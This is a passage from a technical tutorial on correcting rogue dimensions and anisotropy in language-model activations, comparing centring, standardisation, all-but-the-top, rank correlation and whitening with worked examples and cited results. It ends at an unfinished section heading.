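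Removing the rogue direction lowers the standard deviation to 6.7 and raises the AUROC to 0.98, although the cosine rises only from 0.53 to 0.67. Even with 2,000 positives and a cosine of 0.99, the detector that keeps the rogue direction reaches an AUROC of only 0.88. The size of this improvement depends on the assumption that the concept has no component in the rogue direction. If it has one, removing that direction discards signal as well as noise.

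## Centring, rescaling and removing directions

Removing the rogue direction fixed the detector in the last example, but only because the analyst knew the direction and the concept had no component along it. In practice, analysts choose among a few general corrections that don't require this knowledge.

Four imaginary tokens show how these corrections differ. Their first two coordinates encode meaning. The third is a rogue dimension unrelated to meaning, with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 5.

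| Token | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat | 1 | −1 | 12 |
| kitten | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| tax | −1 | 1 | 12 |
| levy | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Raw cosine puts "cat" closer to "tax" than to "kitten" because "cat" and "tax" share the value 12. A useful similarity score should put "cat" closer to "kitten". In the formulas below, x is an activation vector, m is the mean vector of a reference sample, sᵢ is the standard deviation of coordinate i, and u is the direction in which the sample varies most.

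| Correction | Formula | cat–kitten | cat–tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | cos(x, y) | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Baseline subtraction | cos(x, y) − average cosine of random pairs | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Centring | x − m | −0.85 | 0.85 |
| Standardisation | (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| All-but-the-top, one direction | (x − m) − [u·(x − m)]u | 1 | −1 |
| Ranks | replace each xᵢ by its rank within x, then correlate | 1 | 0.5 |

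**Baseline subtraction** takes the same number from every score in a layer, so it doesn't change the order of the scores or the gap between those of rare and common words. It therefore doesn't correct for frequency. Ethayarajh estimated each layer's baseline from 1,000 random word occurrences. For a rare word, a baseline estimated from random pairs of similarly rare words would be a better comparison.

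**Centring** turns the third coordinate into 5 or −5, which is still much larger than the other two. It removes the rogue dimension's mean but none of its variance. In this example, it makes the scores worse, because "cat" and "kitten" now look like near-opposites.

**Standardisation** gives every coordinate a variance of 1. The rogue dimension then counts only as much as any other coordinate, contributing a third of the total variance here and 1/768 in GPT-2. Standardisation rescales each coordinate separately, so it fails if the large variance lies along a diagonal. If all 768 coordinates rise and fall together, they have similar standard deviations, and dividing by those changes very little. Standardisation also leaves the correlations between coordinates in place, whereas full whitening would remove them.

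*All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) subtracts the mean and then removes the top few principal components, the directions of greatest variance, which need not line up with individual coordinates. Mu and Viswanath suggest removing about one component for every hundred coordinates. In the example, the variance is 25 along the rogue dimension and 2 along the direction that separates animals from taxes. Removing one component therefore gives a perfect result, but removing two also deletes the direction that separates animals from taxes.

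Mu and Viswanath's printed formula mistakenly subtracts u·x where the table has u·(x − m), and *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) repeats the slip for contextual vectors. Code that followed the formula literally would leave −7 in every token's third coordinate and give "cat" and "tax" a cosine of 0.92.

**Ranks** need no reference sample, which helps when a concept has few examples. The rogue dimension ranks first in all four tokens, which adds 0.5 to every correlation. With 768 coordinates, it would add at most about 0.004. But ranks discard size, so if a concept raises only a coordinate that already ranks first, the ranks don't change.

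### Agreement with human ratings

Timkey and van Schijndel compared four of these corrections on BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. They averaged each word's activation vectors over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences and computed similarities for 4,577 word pairs from four datasets of human ratings (RG65, WS353, SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500). They measured how well each model's ranking of the pairs matched the human ranking.

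| Correction | Agreement with people, compared with raw cosine |
| --- | --- |
| Standardisation | Best overall; consistently better except in BERT's early layers |
| Ranks | Better in every layer of every model, but often by less |
| All-but-the-top, seven components | Generally better, but still poor in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 |
| Centring | Better in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet |

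Centring failed in those final layers because, as in the example, one to three coordinates had such high variance that they still determined which pairs looked similar. All-but-the-top was sensitive to the number of components removed: removing one instead of seven worked better in RoBERTa, but no number gave a significant improvement in GPT-2's last layer. After standardisation, similarities in the last layers matched human judgements about as well as those in the middle layers. Rogue dimensions had hidden the last layers' information about word meaning, which led earlier researchers to conclude that those layers lose it.

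These 2021 results, from models with 768 coordinates, provide little evidence about rare words. Timkey and van Schijndel dropped words that appeared in too few sentences, which excluded the rarest ones. Averaging over hundreds of sentences also hid the differences in spread that make cosine depend on frequency.

Mu and Viswanath tested all-but-the-top on rare words, though with older methods that give each word a single vector. On a dataset of rarely used words, it raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.46 to 0.52 for GloVe and from 0.537 to 0.543 for Word2Vec. They describe the gains as consistent across seven datasets, but GloVe's score on RG65 fell from 0.77 to 0.74. They computed the mean and principal components over the whole vocabulary, counting each word type once, so the correction is fitted largely to rare words.

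Tests on newer models show smaller and less regular effects:

- *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) compared language models with people on a similarity task that uses three words at a time. In most models, centring slightly improved agreement.
- *From Associations to Activations* (2026) predicted the similarity of words' activation vectors from the model's own word associations and other measures. Centring improved the predictions, but the method also worked without it.
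- *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) standardised Llama 2's vectors for sentences containing noun compounds and correlated the similarity scores from before and after. The correlation was 0.96 in natural English sentences but 0.65 in neutral ones, so the effect of a correction can depend heavily on the prompts even within one model.

Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, ran a larger comparison on models that turn a whole text into one vector of length 1. They estimated the mean from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences and tested each correction on hundreds of tasks. The table gives the change in average score, in percentage points. For the third and fourth columns, they rescaled each vector to length 1 after the correction.

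| Model | Length of the mean vector | Centring | Removing the mean's direction | All-but-the-top, one component | All-but-the-top, three | Removing a random direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.59 | +0.62 | +0.56 | +0.58 | 0.00 |
| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | +0.40 | +0.69 | +0.87 | +0.78 | −0.02 |
| bge-base | 0.59 | +0.22 | +0.23 | +0.26 | +0.14 | −0.01 |
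| nomic | 0.59 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| MiniLM | 0.19 | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.12 | −0.01 |

The gains are small even where the anisotropy is severe. One model's mean vector has length 0.85, which implies an average cosine of about 0.72 between random texts, yet no correction improved that model's score by a full point. Full whitening made all five models worse. Centring without restoring the vectors' length changed scores by no more than about 0.15 points. Cosines after centring are the same whether or not length is restored, so the difference in scores between the two versions must come from tasks that depend on vector length.

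Ren and colleagues found that, across 38 models, removing the direction of the mean vector helped classification more in models with longer mean vectors (r = 0.72). They had added models with long mean vectors after noticing this pattern, so the sample overstates how often the correction helps.

### What the corrections do to a concept direction

Centring has no effect on a difference of means, because the mean cancels:

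(μ₊ − m) − (μ₋ − m) = μ₊ − μ₋

Centring the activations does not change a difference of means, because the same vector is subtracted from both classes. It also does not help a linear probe separate the classes, since the probe's offset b can absorb any constant shift.

Centring matters when there are no negative examples. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) averaged GPT-2 XL's activations separately over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then found the vocabulary items with the highest dot products with each average. Without centring, all three genres gave the same top five, beginning with "unthinkable" and "enormous". After they subtracted the average over a sample of training text, fantasy gave "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical".

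The same correction improved steering. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged GPT-J's activations over solved examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and added the result to the model's activations on a new question. Centring raised average accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7% at layer 15. Most of the gain came from two tasks, and centring did not help at every layer. Changes in anisotropy between layers did not seem to predict where it would help.

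This kind of centring is a difference of means with general text as the negative class. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024), for example, subtracts the mean over part of GPT-2's training data. The resulting direction includes everything that distinguishes the positive examples from general text. If those examples are chat transcripts in which a model deceives a user, subtracting the mean of web pages yields a direction for chat transcripts as well as for deception. Subtracting the mean of honest chat transcripts would isolate deception better.

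Standardisation changes a difference of means, and it can repair the detector from the previous section. The rogue dimension then adds no more noise than any other, and the AUROC rises from 0.55 to 0.98, the same as when that dimension is removed. Standardisation also keeps any information about the concept in the rogue dimension, so it is safer than removal when the analyst doesn't know whether the dimension contains any.

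The two corrections can lead to opposite conclusions on a real model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, examined whether a model's refusal direction lies within a "moral subspace", the space spanned by three directions that separate moral from neutral text. In Qwen2.5-7B, one coordinate held 59% of the variance, and the participation ratio of the activations was 1.0. Standardisation raised it to 39. The test compared how much of the refusal direction fell inside the subspace with how much of some control directions did:

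| Correction | Refusal direction | Control directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standardisation | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Removing the highest-variance dimensions | 0.21 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

The refusal direction's score hardly differs between the two rows, and the conclusion reverses because the controls change. The same thing happened in Llama-3.1-8B. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that when the two corrections disagree, no correction can fix the comparison, and the analyst needs a different prompt format or token position. In OLMo-3, where no coordinate held more than 1.4% of the variance, raw and standardised activations led to the same conclusion.

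Standardisation can also appear to help more than it does. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reports that standardisation sharpened a result in GPT-OSS, where the refusal direction was closer to a harm direction than to the rest of the moral subspace. The raw scores were 0.57 and 0.22, and the standardised scores were 0.49 and 0.13. The ratio rose from 2.6 to 3.8, but the difference rose only from 0.35 to 0.36. Readers can check this kind of claim when a paper reports both raw and standardised results, as *Everyone Was Right* (2026) does for part of speech.

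### The sample behind the mean and the scale

Every correction except ranks depends on a reference sample, and for a rare concept the choice of sample can matter more than the choice of correction. Suppose a coordinate has a variance of 1, and a concept raises it by 10 whenever it is present. If the concept appears in a proportion p of the reference tokens, the coordinate's standard deviation is √(1 + 100p(1 − p)). Standardisation divides the shift of 10 by that number:

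| Proportion of reference tokens with the concept | Standard deviation | Shift after standardisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 5.10 | 2.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.05 | 9.5 |

If two concepts have the same effect on the activations, the rarer one therefore looks almost five times as strong after standardisation on running text. The analyst can get the same difference for a single concept by standardising once on general text and once on a labelled dataset in which half the examples are positive.

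The danger is greater with all-but-the-top. A rare concept adds little variance in general text, so it is unlikely to be among the top components. In the balanced dataset it adds much more, and could become the first component removed. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) avoids this by estimating the components from text without the concept. It derives directions for 171 emotions from stories, then removes the principal components that account for half the variance in 1,004 neutral dialogues. An emotion is therefore not removed merely because it is common in the stories. However, this method can still remove part of an emotion's direction if it overlaps with something that varies in neutral dialogue. For example, removing the second coordinate of a concept direction (3, 4) removes 64% of its squared length.

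A few extreme tokens can also ruin estimates of scale. In *The Psychology of an AI Hacker*, an early version of the steering code set the strength of each intervention from the average length of the activation vectors in a batch. The first token and others that attract surplus attention had vectors 10 to 100 times longer than ordinary ones, which inflated the average so much that the steering crashed the model's text generation. Reblitz-Richardson recommends excluding such tokens and computing the standard deviations from text with the same format and token positions as the test.

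Clipping is another way to limit extreme values. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) clips values in the five highest-variance coordinates at three standard deviations from each coordinate's mean before computing the participation ratio. Clipping suits massive activations, which are huge on a few tokens, but not a coordinate that varies widely across all tokens. It would not change the "cat" and "tax" example, because 12 and 2 are each only one standard deviation from the mean.

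### Corrections for word frequency

None of these methods uses a word's frequency, although some may reduce its influence. Mu and Viswanath found that the top two principal components of older word vectors track frequency, so removing them should remove part of frequency's effect. Zhou and colleagues left open whether such post-processing would help with BERT's contextual vectors. They tried a linear frequency term, but it barely improved predictions of human ratings, and they concluded that a linear correction cannot solve the problem.

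Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023), in *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting*, instead adjust the cosine itself. With f for a word's frequency, the adjusted score is

cos(x, y) / [α(x)α(y)], where α = 1 + 0.00427 × (4.821 − log f)

Function words such as "the" have their own constants. All the constants were chosen to maximise accuracy on the same-or-different labels of the Word-in-Context dataset. With natural logarithms, α is about 0.96 for a word that occurs a million times, so the score for two of its occurrences rises by about 8%. Two identical vectors would score 1.08, above the maximum cosine of 1.

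The argument for the correction is that frequent words have longer vectors and that dividing by these lengths lowers the cosine. This is doubtful because cosine does not depend on vector length. In effect, the formula raises the similarity scores of common words.

The bonus helps common words. It roughly halved the decline of cosine with frequency, and on new examples the share of same-meaning pairs that the method recognised rose from 75% to 84%. But the share of its "same" labels that were correct fell from 64% to 61%, because pairs with different meanings get the bonus too. Rare words gain almost nothing. The formula gives α = 1 at about 124 occurrences, and cosine still overstated similarity among the least frequent words in the test. Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues, who tested only BERT, argue that rare words need better vectors rather than adjusted scores.

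Better vectors require a change in training. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (Diehl Martinez et al., 2024) changes the model's training target. Ordinary training gives the correct token a target probability of 1. Syntactic smoothing gives it 1 − α and divides α among the other tokens, with more for those that occur as the same parts of speech as the correct token. A rare verb then gets some training signal whenever any verb is the correct answer. Label smoothing, an older method, divides α equally among the other tokens.

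To measure frequency bias, they used pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical, such as "Grace's piano teachers are known" and "Grace's piano teachers are replied". The model should assign the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The bias is the model's accuracy when the grammatical sentence has the more common words, minus its accuracy when the grammatical sentence has the rarer ones.

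| Training | Frequency bias (points) | Mean cosine | Accuracy on all pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 9.8 | 0.51 | 71.4% |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.40 | 73.2% |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.40 | 73.0% |
| Syntactic smoothing, α = 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.40 | 73.2% |
| Syntactic smoothing, α = 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.34 | 72.1% |
| Syntactic smoothing, α falling from 0.8 to 0 | 5.2 | 0.31 | 72.2% |

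Syntactic smoothing can remove frequency bias almost entirely. The bias and mean cosine correlated at 0.73 across training checkpoints, but more label smoothing halved the bias without changing the mean cosine, and the model with the lowest mean cosine still had a bias of 5.2 points. A drop in anisotropy is therefore not enough to show that a model is not biased against rare words.

The benefit for rare concepts is uncertain, because the extra signal concerns grammar. It can teach the model that "obnebulated" is a verb but not that it means "covered in mist". Two rare nouns with unrelated meanings receive much the same signal, which might make them harder to tell apart, though Diehl Martinez and colleagues did not test for this. With α = 0.5, accuracy on one test of inference between sentences fell from 69.6% to 67.2%. They trained an eight-layer encoder on about 10 million tokens and have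 not yet tried the method on decoders or larger datasets.

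## Whitening and the choice of inner product

Unlike standardisation, whitening removes the correlations between coordinates, so that activation vectors have a variance of 1 in every direction. It also changes the angles between concept directions, and so affects which concepts count as similar or perpendicular.

### From covariance matrix to whitening

Let m be the mean and Σ the covariance matrix of a reference sample. Multiplying the centred vectors by a matrix A changes their covariance matrix from Σ to AΣAᵀ, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. Whitening needs an A that turns this into the identity matrix I, which has variances of 1 and covariances of 0:

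AΣAᵀ = I

The usual solution is A = Σ^(−1/2). It splits a vector into components along the eigenvectors of Σ and divides each component by the standard deviation in that direction, which is the square root of the eigenvalue. Any other solution differs only by a rotation, which preserves lengths and angles.

The four points from the first section have mean (3.5, 3.5), and their covariance matrix has eigenvalue 1 along the rising diagonal and 0.25 along the falling one. Whitening therefore leaves each point's offset from the mean unchanged along the rising diagonal and doubles it along the falling diagonal.

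| Point | Centred | Standardised | Whitened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (4, 3) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.63, −0.63) | (1, −1) |
| (3, 4) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−0.63, 0.63) | (−1, 1) |
| (4.5, 4.5) | (1, 1) | (1.26, 1.26) | (1, 1) |
| (2.5, 2.5) | (−1, −1) | (−1.26, −1.26) | (−1, −1) |

The whitened points are the corners of a square. Standardisation only enlarges the original shape, because the two coordinates have the same variance.

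After whitening, the dot product of two directions u and v equals uᵀΣ⁻¹v. Whitening is thus equivalent to replacing the ordinary dot product with another inner product, a rule that defines lengths and angles. In this example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular under the ordinary dot product but have a cosine of −0.6 under the new one.

### Too few examples

Whitening divides by the square root of every eigenvalue, so it is undefined when some eigenvalues are zero, as they are when there are fewer examples than dimensions. An analyst with 50 examples could whiten within the 49 dimensions those examples span, but for almost any 50 examples, all the whitened vectors would have the same length and every pair would have the same cosine. That cosine is −1/(n − 1) for n examples, or about −0.02 here. Even if ten of the examples were near-copies, they would look as unrelated to one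 another as to the other 40.

With more examples than dimensions, whitening is defined but can still be unstable. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the smallest eigenvalue of the estimated covariance matrix is near (1 − √(d/n))² and the largest is near (1 + √(d/n))². With 8,192 examples in 4,096 dimensions, these are about 0.086 and 2.9. Whitening would then stretch some directions almost six times as much as others, although it should leave them all unchanged.

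This problem doesn't show up in the examples used to estimate the covariance matrix, because whitening makes their average squared length equal the number of dimensions, whatever their distribution. If the data are normally distributed, new examples from the same source would have an average squared length about twice as large.

*Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, 2026) identifies a published result that depended on a similar identity. Betser and colleagues had whitened the vectors of 5,000 images and reported that the standard deviation of their lengths, 3.94, agreed with a theoretical value of 3.96 for normal data. Whitening guarantees this agreement for any distribution, because the theoretical value was calculated from the sample's own mean length. The correct value for normal data is 0.707. To avoid this problem, Ahnouch and Elaachak estimate the whitening matrix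 on half of the data and measure the other half. They also compare the results with a matched null, which is artificial normal data with the same mean and covariance.

Shrinkage makes whitening possible with few examples by mixing the covariance matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α)Σ + ατI

Here τ is the average eigenvalue and α is between 0 and 1. Shrinkage pulls every eigenvalue towards the average, so none is zero. For the four points, α = 0.5 changes the eigenvalues from 1 and 0.25 to 0.81 and 0.44. Whitening then stretches the falling diagonal by a factor of 1.36 relative to the rising one, compared with 2 without shrinkage. With α = 1, the cloud keeps its original shape.

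Shrinkage cannot supply information that the examples lack. For 50 examples of isotropic data in 4,096 dimensions, 49 estimated eigenvalues average about 82 and the rest are zero, although all the true values are 1. Whitening then shrinks the 49 directions relative to the others by a factor of about 27 with α = 0.1 and about 3 with α = 0.9, when the correct factor is 1. Estimating Σ from general text is safer for a rare concept because activation vectors are plentiful there, but the matrix then describes the spread of general text rather than the spread of the concept's own activation vectors.

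### Zipfian whitening

The covariance matrix of a vocabulary depends on how much weight each word gets. Zipfian whitening, which Yokoi and colleagues propose for tables with one vector per word, weights each word w by its frequency p(w) at both steps:

- The mean m is the sum of p(w)·w over all words.
- The covariance matrix is the sum of p(w)·(w − m)(w − m)ᵀ over all words.

The rest of the procedure is the same as for ordinary whitening. In the earlier example, a language has one common word at (1, 0), which makes up 99% of text, and one rare word at (0, 1). With equal weights, both words are at a distance of 1 from the mean after whitening. With frequency weights, the mean lies close to the common word, so the common word is at a distance of 0.1 after whitening and the rare word is at 9.95. Frequency weighting therefore places rare words farther from the mean than common ones.

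Yokoi and colleagues tested this on STS-B, a benchmark that compares similarity scores for sentence pairs against human ratings. For GloVe and Word2Vec, they computed each sentence's vector from its word vectors.

| Vectors | Unprocessed | Centring, equal weights | Centring, frequency weights | Whitening, equal weights | Whitening, frequency weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe | 46.17 | 45.17 | 52.25 | 52.21 | 66.92 |
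| Word2Vec | 56.98 | 55.85 | 58.84 | 56.03 | 66.50 |
| BERT | 63.75 | 64.04 | 64.82 | 60.53 | 64.91 |
| RoBERTa | 60.75 | 60.34 | 61.30 | 61.31 | 65.59 |

For GloVe, Zipfian whitening, which weights words by frequency, adds almost 21 points, compared with 6 for ordinary whitening. Some of the gain probably comes from the way word vectors combine into sentence vectors. Rare words have longer vectors after Zipfian whitening, so they dominate the sum, while "the" contributes almost nothing. The gain is therefore better evidence that Zipfian whitening helps when comparing sentences than that it helps when comparing two rare words.

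BERT and RoBERTa need no explicit frequency weights because common words already supply more of the activation vectors in running text. Yokoi and colleagues tested whether this matters by scaling each vector by the reciprocal of its word's frequency, which cancels the weighting. Scores after whitening fell by more than four points in both models. Whitening is therefore already Zipfian when it uses activations from running text, but not when it uses the vocabulary table.

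The same choice affects measures of anisotropy. Yokoi and colleagues correlated the evenness of the eigenvalues with the STS-B score across several sets of word vectors. The correlation was 0.90 with frequency weights and −0.21 with equal weights. Mean cosine (−0.07) and IsoScore (0.00) were almost uncorrelated with the STS-B score. The comparison included post-processed vectors, and Zipfian whitening gets a perfect evenness score by construction, so the 0.90 correlation may partly repeat the results in the table.

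### The causal inner product

Whitening may have a justification beyond statistical convenience. A model's predictions don't determine which inner product to use, so a principled choice needs some further requirement. Park, Choe and Veitch proposed that two concepts should have perpendicular directions if they can vary independently. For example, one can change a noun from English to French without changing whether it refers to a man or a woman. They call such concepts causally separable, and they call an inner product that makes all such pairs perpendicular a causal inner product.

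A concept such as male–female has one direction among the unembedding vectors, roughly "queen" minus "king", and another among the activation vectors. Adding the second direction to an activation makes "queen" more probable relative to "king" without affecting separable concepts. Park and colleagues proved that, under some assumptions, a causal inner product maps the first direction onto the second, so an analyst could use one vector both to measure the concept and to steer the model.

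As an explicit example, they whiten the unembedding vectors. With γ(y) for the unembedding vector of vocabulary item y, and with the mean and Σ computed over the vocabulary, the new vector is

g(y) = Σ^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean)

The activation vectors need the opposite transformation, as the general formula in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* implies. Multiplying them by Σ^(1/2) offsets the whitening of the unembedding vectors, so their dot products stay the same. Subtracting the mean unembedding vector shifts every logit by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax probabilities. The causal inner product therefore stretches the activations along the directions in which the unembedding vectors vary most, rather than whitening them. Multiplying activations by Σ^(−1/2) gives a different geometry. The covariance matrix Σ also counts each vocabulary item once,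 the weighting that did worse in Yokoi and colleagues' tests.

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Choe, Veitch and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to categories. It represents a single feature as a vector and a category as a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one corner for each member. It represents hierarchy with right angles; for instance, the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". The paper reports this pattern in Gemma-2B and across WordNet, a large database of word relations.

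### Perpendicular by default

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that these patterns would appear whether or not the model had learned anything about the categories. They ran the original code on three kinds of material that should not produce the patterns:

- Emotion words, where the vectors for joy came out perpendicular to those for sadness, although one might expect opposites to have a negative cosine.
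- Five nonsense categories, each a list of around a hundred unrelated objects.
- A random, untrained unembedding matrix.

All three produced much the same right angles, and the nonsense categories and the untrained matrix also produced polytopes.

The explanation is simplest when there are no more vocabulary items than dimensions, because whitening can then make all their vectors perpendicular. If the vocabulary is the letters a to f, the whitened vectors can be (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and so on. An invented category containing a, b and c can be represented by their average, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0). The difference between a and this average is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0), and its dot product with the average is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. The category is meaningless, but it satisfies the same relation as "animal" and "mammal". Golechha and colleagues use the sum of the three vectors instead of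 the average, which gives a dot product of −2, but taking the average repairs their argument.

Real models have many more vocabulary items than dimensions, so the right angles are only approximate. Random directions in n dimensions have cosines that average 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.022 for the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B. Observed cosines are surprising only if they are clearly smaller than that. Random points form polytopes just as easily, since a new random point in a high-dimensional space almost never falls inside the shape formed by a few others.

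Together, the experiments show that right angles after whitening are not evidence that a model has learned a hierarchy. The nonsense categories and the untrained matrix support this most strongly. The emotion words are weaker evidence, because joy and sadness are both emotions and people write about them in similar contexts, so it isn't obvious that their vectors should point in opposite directions. The experiments don't show that the causal inner product is wrong, since a correct inner product would also make separable concepts perpendicular.

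The theory defines a concept through pairs of single vocabulary items, such as "king" and "queen". Golechha and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to define safety concepts such as sycophancy or truthfulness this way.

### A test with a matched spectrum

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether different languages share the geometry of the causal inner product. If they do, whitening should make it easier to carry a concept direction from one language to another. The test covered 27 concepts, such as male–female and country–capital, in 17 models and four pairs of languages. The researchers whitened each language's vectors with the covariance of that language's unembedding vectors and found the rotation that best aligned the two sets. They then rotated each concept direction into the second language, undid the whitening, and computed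 its cosine with that language's own direction for the concept.

Their matched null kept the eigenvalues of each covariance matrix, known as its spectrum, but replaced the eigenvectors with random ones.

| Method | How often it beat alignment without whitening | Average gain in cosine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real whitening | 50.3% | 0.0009 |
| Whitening with random eigenvectors | 51.0% | 0.0010 |

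The two methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.95). Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit of whitening comes from its general effect on the spectrum and not from the particular directions in Σ. However, the table shows almost no benefit, since both methods beat plain alignment only about half the time. A high p-value doesn't prove that two methods are equal, but average gains of 0.001 make a useful advantage in this task unlikely.

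The test may not apply the causal inner product correctly. It multiplies concept directions by Σ^(−1/2), which is right for directions from the unembedding matrix, but directions from activations should be multiplied by Σ^(1/2). The paper's main text defines its concept directions as differences between activation vectors, while an appendix refers to the unembedding matrix. If the directions came from activations, the result is evidence against a common use of whitening more than against Park and colleagues' theory.

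### Evidence in favour of whitening

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, found that their sparse autoencoder (SAE) learned recognisable features from the unembedding matrix of Gemma 2-2B only when they whitened the matrix first. Without whitening, the features had no coherent meaning. In their design, each general feature has a small SAE of its own for more specific features. A "marriage" feature, for example, can have "divorce" and "engagement" beneath it. After whitening, the word "Queen" activated features for royalty and for women.

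The researchers present only examples they selected, with no measurements and no matched null. A few high-variance directions may have dominated the SAE's training objective, and simpler corrections such as standardisation might have helped as much. Their main SAEs also learned meaningful features from unwhitened activations. Before whitening the matrix, they discarded about 70,000 vocabulary items, many of them rare, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare words.

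Research on images gives some support to the idea that learned concepts are perpendicular. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove that, under certain training conditions, a model must give separate concepts perpendicular directions if linear classifiers are to recognise new combinations of them. Directions for different concepts, such as shape and colour, had an average cosine of 0.09 to 0.12 in trained image encoders and 0.32 in an encoder with random weights. Training therefore brought the directions closer to right angles, whereas Golechha and colleagues found the same geometry in trained and random matrices after whitening. The choice of random baseline matters because random vectors in a high-dimensional space have cosines near 0, but the outputs of an untrained network may not.

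### Concept directions in the low-variance tail

Acharya and colleagues noticed that concept directions lie mostly along directions in which the unembedding vectors vary little. They ordered the eigenvectors of Σ from highest to lowest variance and added up each concept direction's squared length along them. On average, a concept direction reached half of its squared length only after the eigenvectors that hold 92.6% of the variance, compared with 75.8% for a random direction.

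A difference of means could produce this result artificially, because subtraction cancels a large component that both words in a pair share along a high-variance direction. Acharya and colleagues therefore also extracted the directions in two other ways.

| Method | Concept direction | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of means | Average difference between the final-layer vectors of paired words | Further into the low-variance tail than random directions in 14 of 17 models |
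| SAE | Directions of the features whose activity differs most between the paired words | Same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B |
| Linear probe | Weights of a logistic regression | Same pattern in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B; the probes failed in Gemma-2-9B |

Acharya and colleagues count all 17 models as confirming the pattern, because an index that compares the concept direction with the variance is negative in every one. But the index is usually negative for random directions too. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, it is −0.16 for random directions and −0.36 for concepts. Comparing concepts with random directions is more informative and reveals three exceptions. Concept directions hardly differ from random ones in the two Llama 3.2 models, and in OLMoE they lie further towards the high-variance end than random ones.

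The SAE results best address the concern about subtraction, and the probes are weaker evidence. When two classes have the same covariance matrix, the best linear detector is the inverse of that matrix times the difference of means, which already favours low-variance directions. The penalty on large weights counteracts this tendency but may not remove it. In Llama-3.2-3B, the pattern appeared with the probes but not with the difference of means.

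Differences between unembedding vectors, such as "queen" minus "king", by contrast lie further towards the high-variance end than differences between random pairs of vocabulary items in the four models for which Acharya and colleagues report figures.

The suggested explanation is that grammar occupies the high-variance directions, so concepts interfere with it less if they lie in other directions. The evidence is mixed. In three of five models, predictions of ordinary text were worse after adding the high-variance part of a concept direction to the activations than after adding the low-variance part, but this was not true of Qwen2.5-3B or Mistral-7B. In six of eight models, the highest-variance tenth of directions contained more information about parts of speech than the lowest-variance tenth, but only by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. Both Qwen 2.5 models showed the reverse.

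All 27 concepts come from pairs of words, and Acharya and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds for abstract concepts such as honesty. Their Σ also describes the unembedding vectors and weights every vocabulary item equally, so a direction with low variance under Σ could have high variance among activations from running text.

### What whitening amplifies

Whitening activations with their own covariance matrix amplifies every low-variance direction, whether or not it is related to the concept. After whitening, all d directions contribute equally to the average squared length, so the k directions that had the most variance contribute k/d of it. Ahnouch and Elaachak measured this change in encoders that turn images and captions into vectors. In one version of CLIP, the top 95 of 768 directions held 66% of the squared length of image vectors before whitening and 12% afterwards. Across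 the encoders, the top directions' share fell from 66–69% to 9–27%. Whitened length therefore depends mostly on directions that had little variance before whitening.

However, these directions carry some signal. In the same version of CLIP, Ahnouch and Elaachak split the low-variance directions into two halves and found that the squared lengths in the two halves were correlated (r = 0.76), but not in matched artificial data. Images with a large whitened length tended to be unusual, with few close neighbours in the collection. In another version of CLIP, whitened length separated photographs of everyday scenes from other kinds of image with an AUROC of 0.895. The low-variance part alone achieved 0.896 and the high-variance part 0.414, which is below chance.

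Whitened length can thus rank inputs by how unusual they are, but it gives poor thresholds. A cut-off that 1% of inputs should exceed under a normal distribution flagged 31% of the images. Ahnouch and Elaachak did not test the activations of language models, so the figures may differ there.

### A faint, rare concept

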